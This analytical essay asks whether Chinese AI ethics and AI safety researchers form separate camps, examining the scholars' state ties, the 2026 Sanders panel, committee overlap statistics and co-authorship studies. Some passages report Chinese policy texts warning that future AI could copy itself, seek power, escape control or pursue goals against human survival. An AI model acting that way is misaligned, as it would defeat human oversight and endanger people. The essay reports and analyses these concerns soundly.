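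Gong Ke is an engineer who has been president of Tianjin University, Nankai University and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. In 2020 he wrote a survey of Chinese AI ethics guidelines with Huang Tiejun and Wu Wenjun. This record does not give him a role in either AI ethics or catastrophic AI risk, because it includes no documented ethics post and no specific warning about catastrophe.

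### Four meanings of "state-connected"

Critics and admirers both describe these scholars as connected to the Chinese state. This description can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

Public employment is the weakest kind of state connection. China's leading universities and research academies are public, so nearly every prominent academic there has this connection, including any who privately dislike the government. It therefore does not explain why officials choose Xue over a colleague.

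Appointment to an advisory committee means more, because a ministry has chosen that person. Permission to speak for China abroad is rarer and often hard to document. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, provides two clear cases from the Delhi summit. It reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, served as the Chinese expert in one of the working groups, and that a younger colleague, Wang Jingyu, joined the Chinese delegation. CnAISDA also describes itself as representing China, so its leaders presumably have permission to act on China's behalf, though that permission may not cover everything they say elsewhere.

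| Person | Public employment | Advisory post | Speaking for China abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | Chair, national AI governance committee; State Council counsellor | Through CnAISDA |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | National AI governance committee | Through CnAISDA; briefed the Security Council as an individual |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | None documented | Through CnAISDA |
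| Fu Ying | Formerly foreign ministry, now Tsinghua | None documented | CnAISDA's main spokesperson |
| Zhang Linghan | China University of Political Science and Law | Committees advising two ministries | None documented; held her UN seat as an individual |
| Gong Ke | Formerly president of two public universities | None documented | None documented |

The fourth meaning, following an official line, has no column because it applies to statements, not people. The same scholar may repeat a ministry's position in one answer and depart from it in the next. Telling which requires comparing the scholar's statement with what officials were saying at the time. Xue's and Zeng's statements from the spring of 2026 are well suited to this comparison.

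### Xue and Zeng at the US Capitol

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in Washington on the danger AI poses to human existence. Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, were the Western guests. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China.

Sanders asked whether people exaggerate when they say AI might wipe out humanity. Zeng said they do not, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He repeated his view that present systems could already bring catastrophe because people overestimate how much the systems understand. He called AI a "mirror", saying that every class of threat his institute had identified matched something in human society and that the systems had learned it from human data.

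Zeng also said that it may be impossible to prove mathematically that an AI is completely safe, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. This was his weakest argument, because neither man's result rules out a proof about one particular program. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Engineers already prove that some small pieces of critical software are correct. Yao makes the safer claim that nobody has such a proof for today's large models.

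Xue spoke mostly about institutions. He said countries had not worked together effectively because the risks are uncertain, rules change more slowly than technology, and rivalry gets in the way. He said the United States and China should find "safe zones" for joint work, such as safety standards, and help poorer countries use AI.

When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue described a process of learning by doing. He said it began with general principles from "the committee that Yi Zeng and I worked together", followed by laws on data and cybersecurity, and then rules for particular technologies such as generative AI. He said the system still had weaknesses.

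His remark about the committee is the best evidence from the evening that the pool of experts is small. Sanders's two Chinese guests had both served on the same committee since 2019. But Sanders invited them, and no Chinese ministry is known to have proposed their names. The invitations more likely came through Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter that Zeng signed. Zeng also told the panel that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Foreign organisers can also keep the pool small by inviting Chinese scholars they have already met.

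### The objections in Washington

Before anyone had spoken at Sanders's meeting of US and Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, so could scientists from the two countries with each other, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

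In May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent described planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, so his objection cannot have been to all talks with China about AI. He evidently cared about who would do the talking and who would set the standards. That concern is reasonable, but a Senate panel cannot set American or global standards, and Xue and Zeng did not ask for that power.

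In an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", quoted by Pekingnology, *The Washington Post* wrote that Zeng and Xue had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. This makes the UN more central than it was in their remarks. Xue named UN bodies among efforts he found fragmented and not effective enough, and he proposed cooperation mainly between the United States and China.

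Xue and Zeng are publicly employed academics who sit on an advisory committee. Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials", but they are not officials in the usual sense, and critics who blur this difference make the two men's remarks sound like government statements. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute made a better criticism in the same article, one that would hold even if Xue and Zeng were entirely sincere. He respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party.

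OpenAI had found that accounts from China were using its models to write covert posts, some of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In July, Rosen (2026) connected this operation with the panel in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, arguing that it made Sanders's efforts look even worse. He offers no evidence that Xue or Zeng had any part in it, and they had talked about controlling advanced AI, not electricity bills.

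### Useful to Beijing, and sincere

There is a better case that such scholars serve Chinese diplomacy, and it doesn't assume a secret operation. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Xue told the Capitol audience that talk of an AI race between the two countries was inaccurate. An American who accepts this has less reason to support restrictions on Chinese technology, and those restrictions affect Xue's own network. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the United States put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founding members, on a trade blacklist.

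Some of Xue's remarks were also close to the official line. In May, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China and the United States needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The same month, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads, also criticised the idea of an AI race. The similarity may come from official guidance, but colleagues at the same university often agree, and many Americans also reject the idea of a race.

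Xue and Zeng's support for the statement on superintelligence is much harder to explain if they were only repeating what Beijing wanted. Chinese policy treats AI as a source of growth, and the statement calls for a halt to work on its most ambitious form. A halt could help whichever country is behind, but it would also bind Chinese laboratories and might preserve an American lead.

Some of the scholars were worried before the state was, which is further evidence that they are sincere, since they can hardly have been following an official line that did not yet exist. Zeng was working on the risks of human-level AI in 2018, Yao began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, and Gao Wen co-wrote his paper on dangerous AI in 2021. Sheehan finds that the Party's leaders began to make clearer statements only in October 2023, after many of the country's elite scientists had spoken up.

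The dates are much weaker evidence of sincerity for Xue and Fu. Xue says that ChatGPT changed his mind, and he joined the paper on extreme risks in the same month that Xi introduced his initiative. Fu signed her first IDAIS statement the following March. They may have been just as sincere, since ChatGPT alarmed many people who weren't trying to please a government, but the timing is also consistent with Xue and Fu following the government's lead.

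A government can also make use of sincere scholars. It doesn't have to tell Zeng what to think if it can give more opportunities to scholars whose honest opinions are convenient, or at least harmless. A scholar who warns about a future superintelligence isn't blaming anyone in Beijing. A Chinese scholar who thought state surveillance was the country's worst AI harm would probably never have been appointed to any of these committees, however good the research behind that view.

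## Does shared membership count against separate camps?

Some Chinese scholars both hold ethics posts and sign warnings of catastrophe, at least partly because the same people get invited to do both. The table lists the main cases. A person can do both without ever connecting the two subjects, so the last column gives any single work in which the scholar deals with both present harms and catastrophic risk.

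| Scholar | Ethics post | UN AI body | Specific warning of catastrophe | One work on both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Several | Advisory Body | Yes | Co-alignment paper; ForesightSafety Bench |
| Xue Lan | Chair, national AI governance committee | No | Yes | April 2024 lecture; *Science* paper |
| Gao Qiqi | National AI governance committee | No | Yes | *Science* paper |
| Huang Tiejun | National AI governance committee | No | Yes | None known; a separate paper on each |
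| Yang Qingfeng | Fudan's technology ethics institute | No | Yes, narrowly | Fudan report |
| Zhou Bowen | National AI governance committee | No | None known | None known |
| Andrew Yao | None documented | No | Yes | *Science* paper |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | None documented | No | Yes, by signature | *Science* paper |
| Fu Ying | None documented | No | Yes, by signature | None known |
| Zhang Linghan | Reported, but the body is unclear | Advisory Body | None known | None known |
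| Wang Jian | None known | Scientific Panel | None known | None known |
| Song Haitao | None known | Scientific Panel | None known | None known |

Five of the 12 have a dual role, and four of those five were on the ministry's committee in 2019. A UN seat is a poor predictor of a dual role, since only one of the four people with a seat has one. Four of the entries in the last column are the same *Science* paper, and most of its authors work outside China. Without that paper, only Zeng, Xue and Yang have a work that covers both subjects.

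A signature is even weaker evidence of how a scholar connects the two subjects. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* doesn't mention bias or privacy, so both a career fairness researcher and someone who thinks fairness research is a waste of time could sign it.

### How many members two bodies share by chance

Two bodies can share members even if each picks its members at random. If one body picks *a* people from a pool of N and another picks *b* from the same pool, each member of the second has an *a*/N chance of also being on the first, so the two bodies share *a* × *b*/N people on average.

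If an ethics committee with 12 members and a dialogue on extreme risks with 8 guests both draw at random from the same pool of 40 experts, they share 12 × 8/40 = 2.4 people on average, and there is about a 45% chance that they share three or more. If the pool has 400 experts, the average falls to 0.24 and the chance of three or more to about 0.1%. Three shared members would therefore be very surprising only if the pool were large.

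China has far more than 400 AI researchers, but even if that rules out chance as an explanation for the overlap, it does not show that Chinese researchers don't divide ethics from safety. Suppose the 400 experts belong to two camps that never speak to each other, except for three brokers whom both bodies always invite. The committee fills its other nine seats with ethicists, and the dialogue fills its other five with safety researchers. The two bodies would again share three people, even though the camps are otherwise separate.

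Even when the pool of experts is small, shared membership doesn't settle whether there are separate camps. Suppose there are only 40 experts, 20 in each camp, and both bodies draw at random from all 40 to get a mixture. They would share 2.4 people on average, the same as if there were no camps, because camp doesn't affect who is drawn.

| Size of pool | Camps | How the bodies choose | Average number shared | Chance of three or more |
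|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | At random | 2.4 | 45% |
| 40 | Two | At random from both camps | 2.4 | 45% |
| 400 | None | At random | 0.24 | 0.1% |
| 400 | Two, with three brokers | All the brokers, then their own camp | 3 | 100% |

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the size of the pool both groups came from. The ministry's committee had seven members on the 2019 list, 25 people working in China signed the first four IDAIS statements, and four people were in both groups. If both groups were drawn at random from a pool of about 44 people, they would share four members on average, since 7 × 25/44 is roughly 4. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in the next catch.

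The method underestimates the size of the pool when some people are more likely to be chosen than others, and eminent professors are very likely to be chosen. The true pool is therefore probably larger than 44 and includes a few people whom everyone asks first. This is useful to know about Chinese committees, but it can't be used to determine whether the people in the pool belong to one camp or two.

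### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. For someone who starts at even odds, a ratio of 10 moves the odds to ten to one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well doesn't help choose between them, even if it fits both perfectly.

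Two bodies share at least three members. The chance of this is 45% if there are no camps and the pool is 40, and 100% if there are two camps and three brokers whom both bodies always invite. The overlap therefore favours camps by a ratio of a little over 2, although shared membership seems at first to count against them.

That figure deserves little weight because the number the broker story predicts is already one of its assumptions. If both bodies got all three brokers only half the time, the chances would be 50% and 45%, a ratio of about 1.1. Under assumptions close to these, shared membership at the top does little to distinguish "no camps" from "camps with brokers".

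Shared membership does rule out the claim that nobody links the two camps, since their organizations would then have no members in common. Zeng's career is enough to refute this claim for China. But the claim is extreme, and it would be false of the United States and Britain too.

The bodies probably don't choose members at random, and some probably want people who know both subjects. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Cybersecurity Law as revised in October 2025 has a new article in which the state promises both to improve AI ethics guidelines and to strengthen the monitoring of risks and oversight of *anquan*. An official who has to carry out that article needs advice on both, and it is convenient to get it from one person. Nearly any senior researcher could give that advice if the field were undivided. If it were divided, the official would look for someone with ties to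 both camps, and such people are easy to find if they already sit on every committee. The official would choose much the same people in either case.

Warnings of catastrophe have become weaker evidence over time for a similar reason. When Zeng spoke to the Security Council in July 2023, China had no official AI safety framework that described losing control of AI. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first came in September 2024. The framework said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other departments issued guidelines for AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

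In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A scholar who repeats the warning now may be worried or may be following the official line, and the statement would sound the same either way. The statements from 2023 and earlier are therefore better evidence of what a scholar thinks. If a scholar first warned of extinction in 2026, that warning should count for much less.

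### A comparison with the West

Shared membership is weak evidence against separate camps, because it is not rare even where researchers have fallen out, as American and British researchers have. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extinction, co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Advisory Body had seats for both Jaan Tallinn, from the field of existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, who works on accountability. The speakers at the safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July 2026 included Bengio, Xue, Zhou and Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who had worked on AI and civil rights in the Biden White House.

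The best measurement of the Western division comes from co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They used a language model to remove accidental matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written together.

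Of these links, 83.1% were within one community. If researchers had chosen their co-authors without regard to community, about half would have been. Among links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were within their community, and among those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were. Both rates are lower than the overall rate because a link between the two communities is counted in each community's rate but only once in the overall rate.

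These numbers exactly match a count with only two groups, yet Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors as "mixed". They must either have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or have assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure describes only the specialists, who would naturally write mostly with one another.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connection between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 45 people, appeared in 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% appeared in 88.1%. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and would collapse without it.

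Their own check makes this less impressive. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels across the same network, 52.9% of the chains still ran through the top 1% of authors, and 86.4% through the top 5%. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with ethics or safety, because a few people in any field write with almost everybody. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

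Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite communities, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The division is real but modest on this measure.

Judging by the shuffled network, a handful of people would link most of Chinese AI research even if it had no camps, so the prominence of Zeng and Xue isn't evidence *for* camps either.

This comparison isn't purely Western, since the twelve conferences are international and Chinese researchers regularly publish at them. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so anyone could add the authors' institutions and calculate the same percentages for researchers in China and in the United States. If the Chinese figure were near 50% and the American one near 83%, that would be much stronger evidence against separate camps in China than shared committee seats are.

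### Sharing a venue without working together

Two groups can deal with a division in several ways, and only some of them are noisy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four:

- **Radical confrontation.** Each side tries to discredit the other. This can bring hidden assumptions into the open, but it often turns into personal attacks.
- **Disengagement.** Researchers avoid the disagreement, perhaps by saying that they would rather get on with technical work.
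- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** The groups share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas. They may divide the labour neatly, so that one handles fairness and the other alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other.
- **Critical bridging.** The groups say exactly where they disagree and then work together on problems they have in common.

Compartmentalised coexistence matters most here because it looks like unity from outside. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, its symptoms include parallel panels, speakers who each state their priorities and avoid hard questions, and researchers who reinvent ideas because they haven't read the other field's work.

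Some Chinese events and reports have these symptoms. The 2026 World AI Conference held separate forums on the Fudan report and on controlling runaway agents, and most of the ethicists and engineers listed in the World Internet Conference's safety report seem not to have written it. In both cases, people from the two fields were at the same event or named in the same document, but there is little sign that they argued with each other or changed each other's minds.

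Zeng's own work is closer to critical bridging in its choice of problems, but less so in its methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, a method almost absent from safety research. In ForesightSafety Bench, Zeng's group tests models for hate speech the same way it tests for power-seeking, by prompting them and measuring how often their responses are unsafe. A Western ethicist might well feel that safety researchers had taken over the subject and excluded ethicists.

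The four categories, though, come from a study of papers rather than people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and deliberately left out how the communities behave and who funds them. They found that the wording of safety papers has grown more like that of ethics papers over the years. This might be a real convergence, but they point out that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

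### Better evidence

Some facts would be likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under the other. The table gives five kinds.

| Evidence | Expected without camps | Expected with camps and brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship below the top | Little-known ethicists and safety researchers write together | Mostly the brokers and their staff do |
| Citations | Each literature uses the other's results | Each mostly cites itself |
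| Students' careers | Students move between the subjects | Students stay in their supervisor's subject |
| Funding | The same grants pay for both | Each field has its own funders or programmes |
| Disputes over priorities | People disagree, but not by field | Ethicists line up against safety researchers |

The Chinese cases include a little joint authorship. The co-alignment paper by Zeng and colleagues has 16 authors, including Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who otherwise appears to work only on safety, and two others from Yang's institute. This cooperation barely extends beyond Zeng's staff, because 15 of the 16 list at least one laboratory or institute that Zeng founded or leads.

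Zeng and colleagues connect the subjects of ethics and safety but not the two professions, since none of the 16 gives an affiliation in philosophy, law or social science. The Fudan report has the opposite gap because its writers and advisers discuss superintelligence, but none of the advisers comes from a frontier safety institute.

A proper study would include papers by less famous researchers, and there are enough of these papers to count. Concordia AI reported in May 2024 that Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial part of them. The field was evidently small, so the short list of experts may reflect how few people worked in it as well as officials' habits.

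Committees below the national level would be useful evidence too. The ethics review rules of April 2026 also require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. If safety researchers commonly sit on these committees at ordinary universities, fame can't be the reason they were appointed. Checking this would require institutions to publish their members' names.

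One specialised body whose leaders are public has a rather narrow membership. Zhou Bowen chairs a national standards group on AI *anquan* that first met in March 2026. AI Safety in China reports that its four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, the testing body CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Zhou was on the 2019 ethics committee, so the two bodies share a member, but no ethics institution is represented among the group's leaders. One would expect this if there were separate camps with a broker between them, but also if officials gave a technical job to technical organisations, so it is weak evidence too.

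The Fudan philosophers cite Concordia's risk framework, so at least some ethicists read what safety researchers write. Chinese safety researchers who rely on Chinese ethicists are harder to find. The best example of someone moving from ethics to safety is Enmeng Lu, who went from ethics codes to co-alignment but worked on both with Zeng. Nobody seems to have traced where the students of Chinese ethicists and safety researchers go next.

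In 2018 a research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology funded Zeng's comparison of ethics principles, which already included AGI, so one grant covered both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that money may be one of the main causes of confrontation in the West, where companies, philanthropists and governments fund different work. If one ministry funded most Chinese work on both subjects, researchers would have less reason to attack each other in front of donors, though they might compete just as hard in private for the ministry's favour. A single early grant is too little evidence to settle the question.

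The Chinese cases do include disputes over priorities. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it is unlikely in the near term. Xue, by contrast, calls loss of control the most worrying kind of risk. The Fudan philosophers rate value alignment as less serious than justice and the digital divide, but they also complain that most ethicists neglect superintelligence.

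These disagreements are real, but they don't divide neatly between ethicists and safety researchers. Xue, a policy scholar with an ethics post, puts loss of control first. The think tank's reason is about likelihood and would make sense to an engineer. This slightly favours the view that China has no separate camps, but there are very few cases, and they come from reports and interviews by established institutions.

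*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) shows what a Western dispute between AI safety and ethics looks like. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

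Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers have decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. They also trace part of the safety movement's intellectual history to eugenics. Their figures should be read with some care, because the model assigned every paper to exactly one class, so a paper that dealt equally with safety and ethics could not be counted as both. But the paper clearly shows that some ethics researchers still see safety research as a rival, and say so in print, more than three years after the pause letter. None of the Chinese scholars in the first table has published anything comparable.

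### The absence of a public quarrel

The best objection to the caution above is that Chinese ethicists don't seem to have denounced talk of extinction as a distraction, despite having many chances to do so during three years of open letters, summits and national rules. If the two groups saw each other as rivals, surely somebody would have said so by now.

The objection has some force, but how much depends on how likely rival camps would be to quarrel in public. Suppose that in a country with open debate, there is a 90% chance that rival camps would have quarrelled publicly by now. Silence would then have a 10% chance if there were camps and be nearly certain if there were none, so it would favour "no camps" by about ten to one. If the chance of a public quarrel in China is only 30%, silence has a 70% chance even with camps, and the ratio falls to about 1.4 to one. The percentages are invented,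 but they show why silence is weaker evidence against rival camps in China than in a country with open debate.

The Chinese figure is probably too low. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI might bring about communism and greatly raise living standards, then broke off because the post might not "clear the censors". If people expect trouble over a hopeful remark about communism, they will probably be careful about calling a colleague's state-funded institute a waste of money. Liu did feel free to attack Anthropic and OpenAI in the same post, but foreign companies are safer targets than Chinese colleagues.

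Silence would also be normal if the camps ignored each other. Even in the English-language debate, where the division is notorious, much of the open hostility has appeared in letters, interviews and social media posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media tend to harden the division. Someone who read only the conference papers might have missed the hostility, and foreigners who know Chinese AI research through official reports and translated speeches are even worse placed to notice any hostility in China.

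Chinese institutions may also be arguing about something else. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an article for an American think tank, Lee (2026) describes the main tension in China as between control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator worry that AI will weaken the Party's control over information and social order, while the economic planners and the industry ministry want everyone to adopt AI quickly. In an essay that September, the minister of state security listed six kinds of AI risk and began with political security.

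Lee also describes a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, which seems to have much less authority than either the security or the industrial agencies. Lee counts both the science ministry's rules on ethics review and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines among this community's activities. If people inside the government see it the same way, ethicists and safety researchers are two weak groups with the same strong opponents, and they would have good reason to keep their differences quiet. Relations between the two groups would then be better in China than in the West, but the groups would still be separate.

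Still, the silence is some evidence against a rivalry. The Party has no obvious reason to forbid a philosopher from arguing that biased algorithms deserve more attention than superintelligence, provided the philosopher names no Chinese official or policy, so an academic journal could publish that argument at little risk to anyone. Searching Chinese philosophy and computing journals for such arguments would therefore be a fairer test than reading the speeches and joint reports that foreigners usually read. If the search found none, that would be decent evidence that the rivalry doesn't exist.
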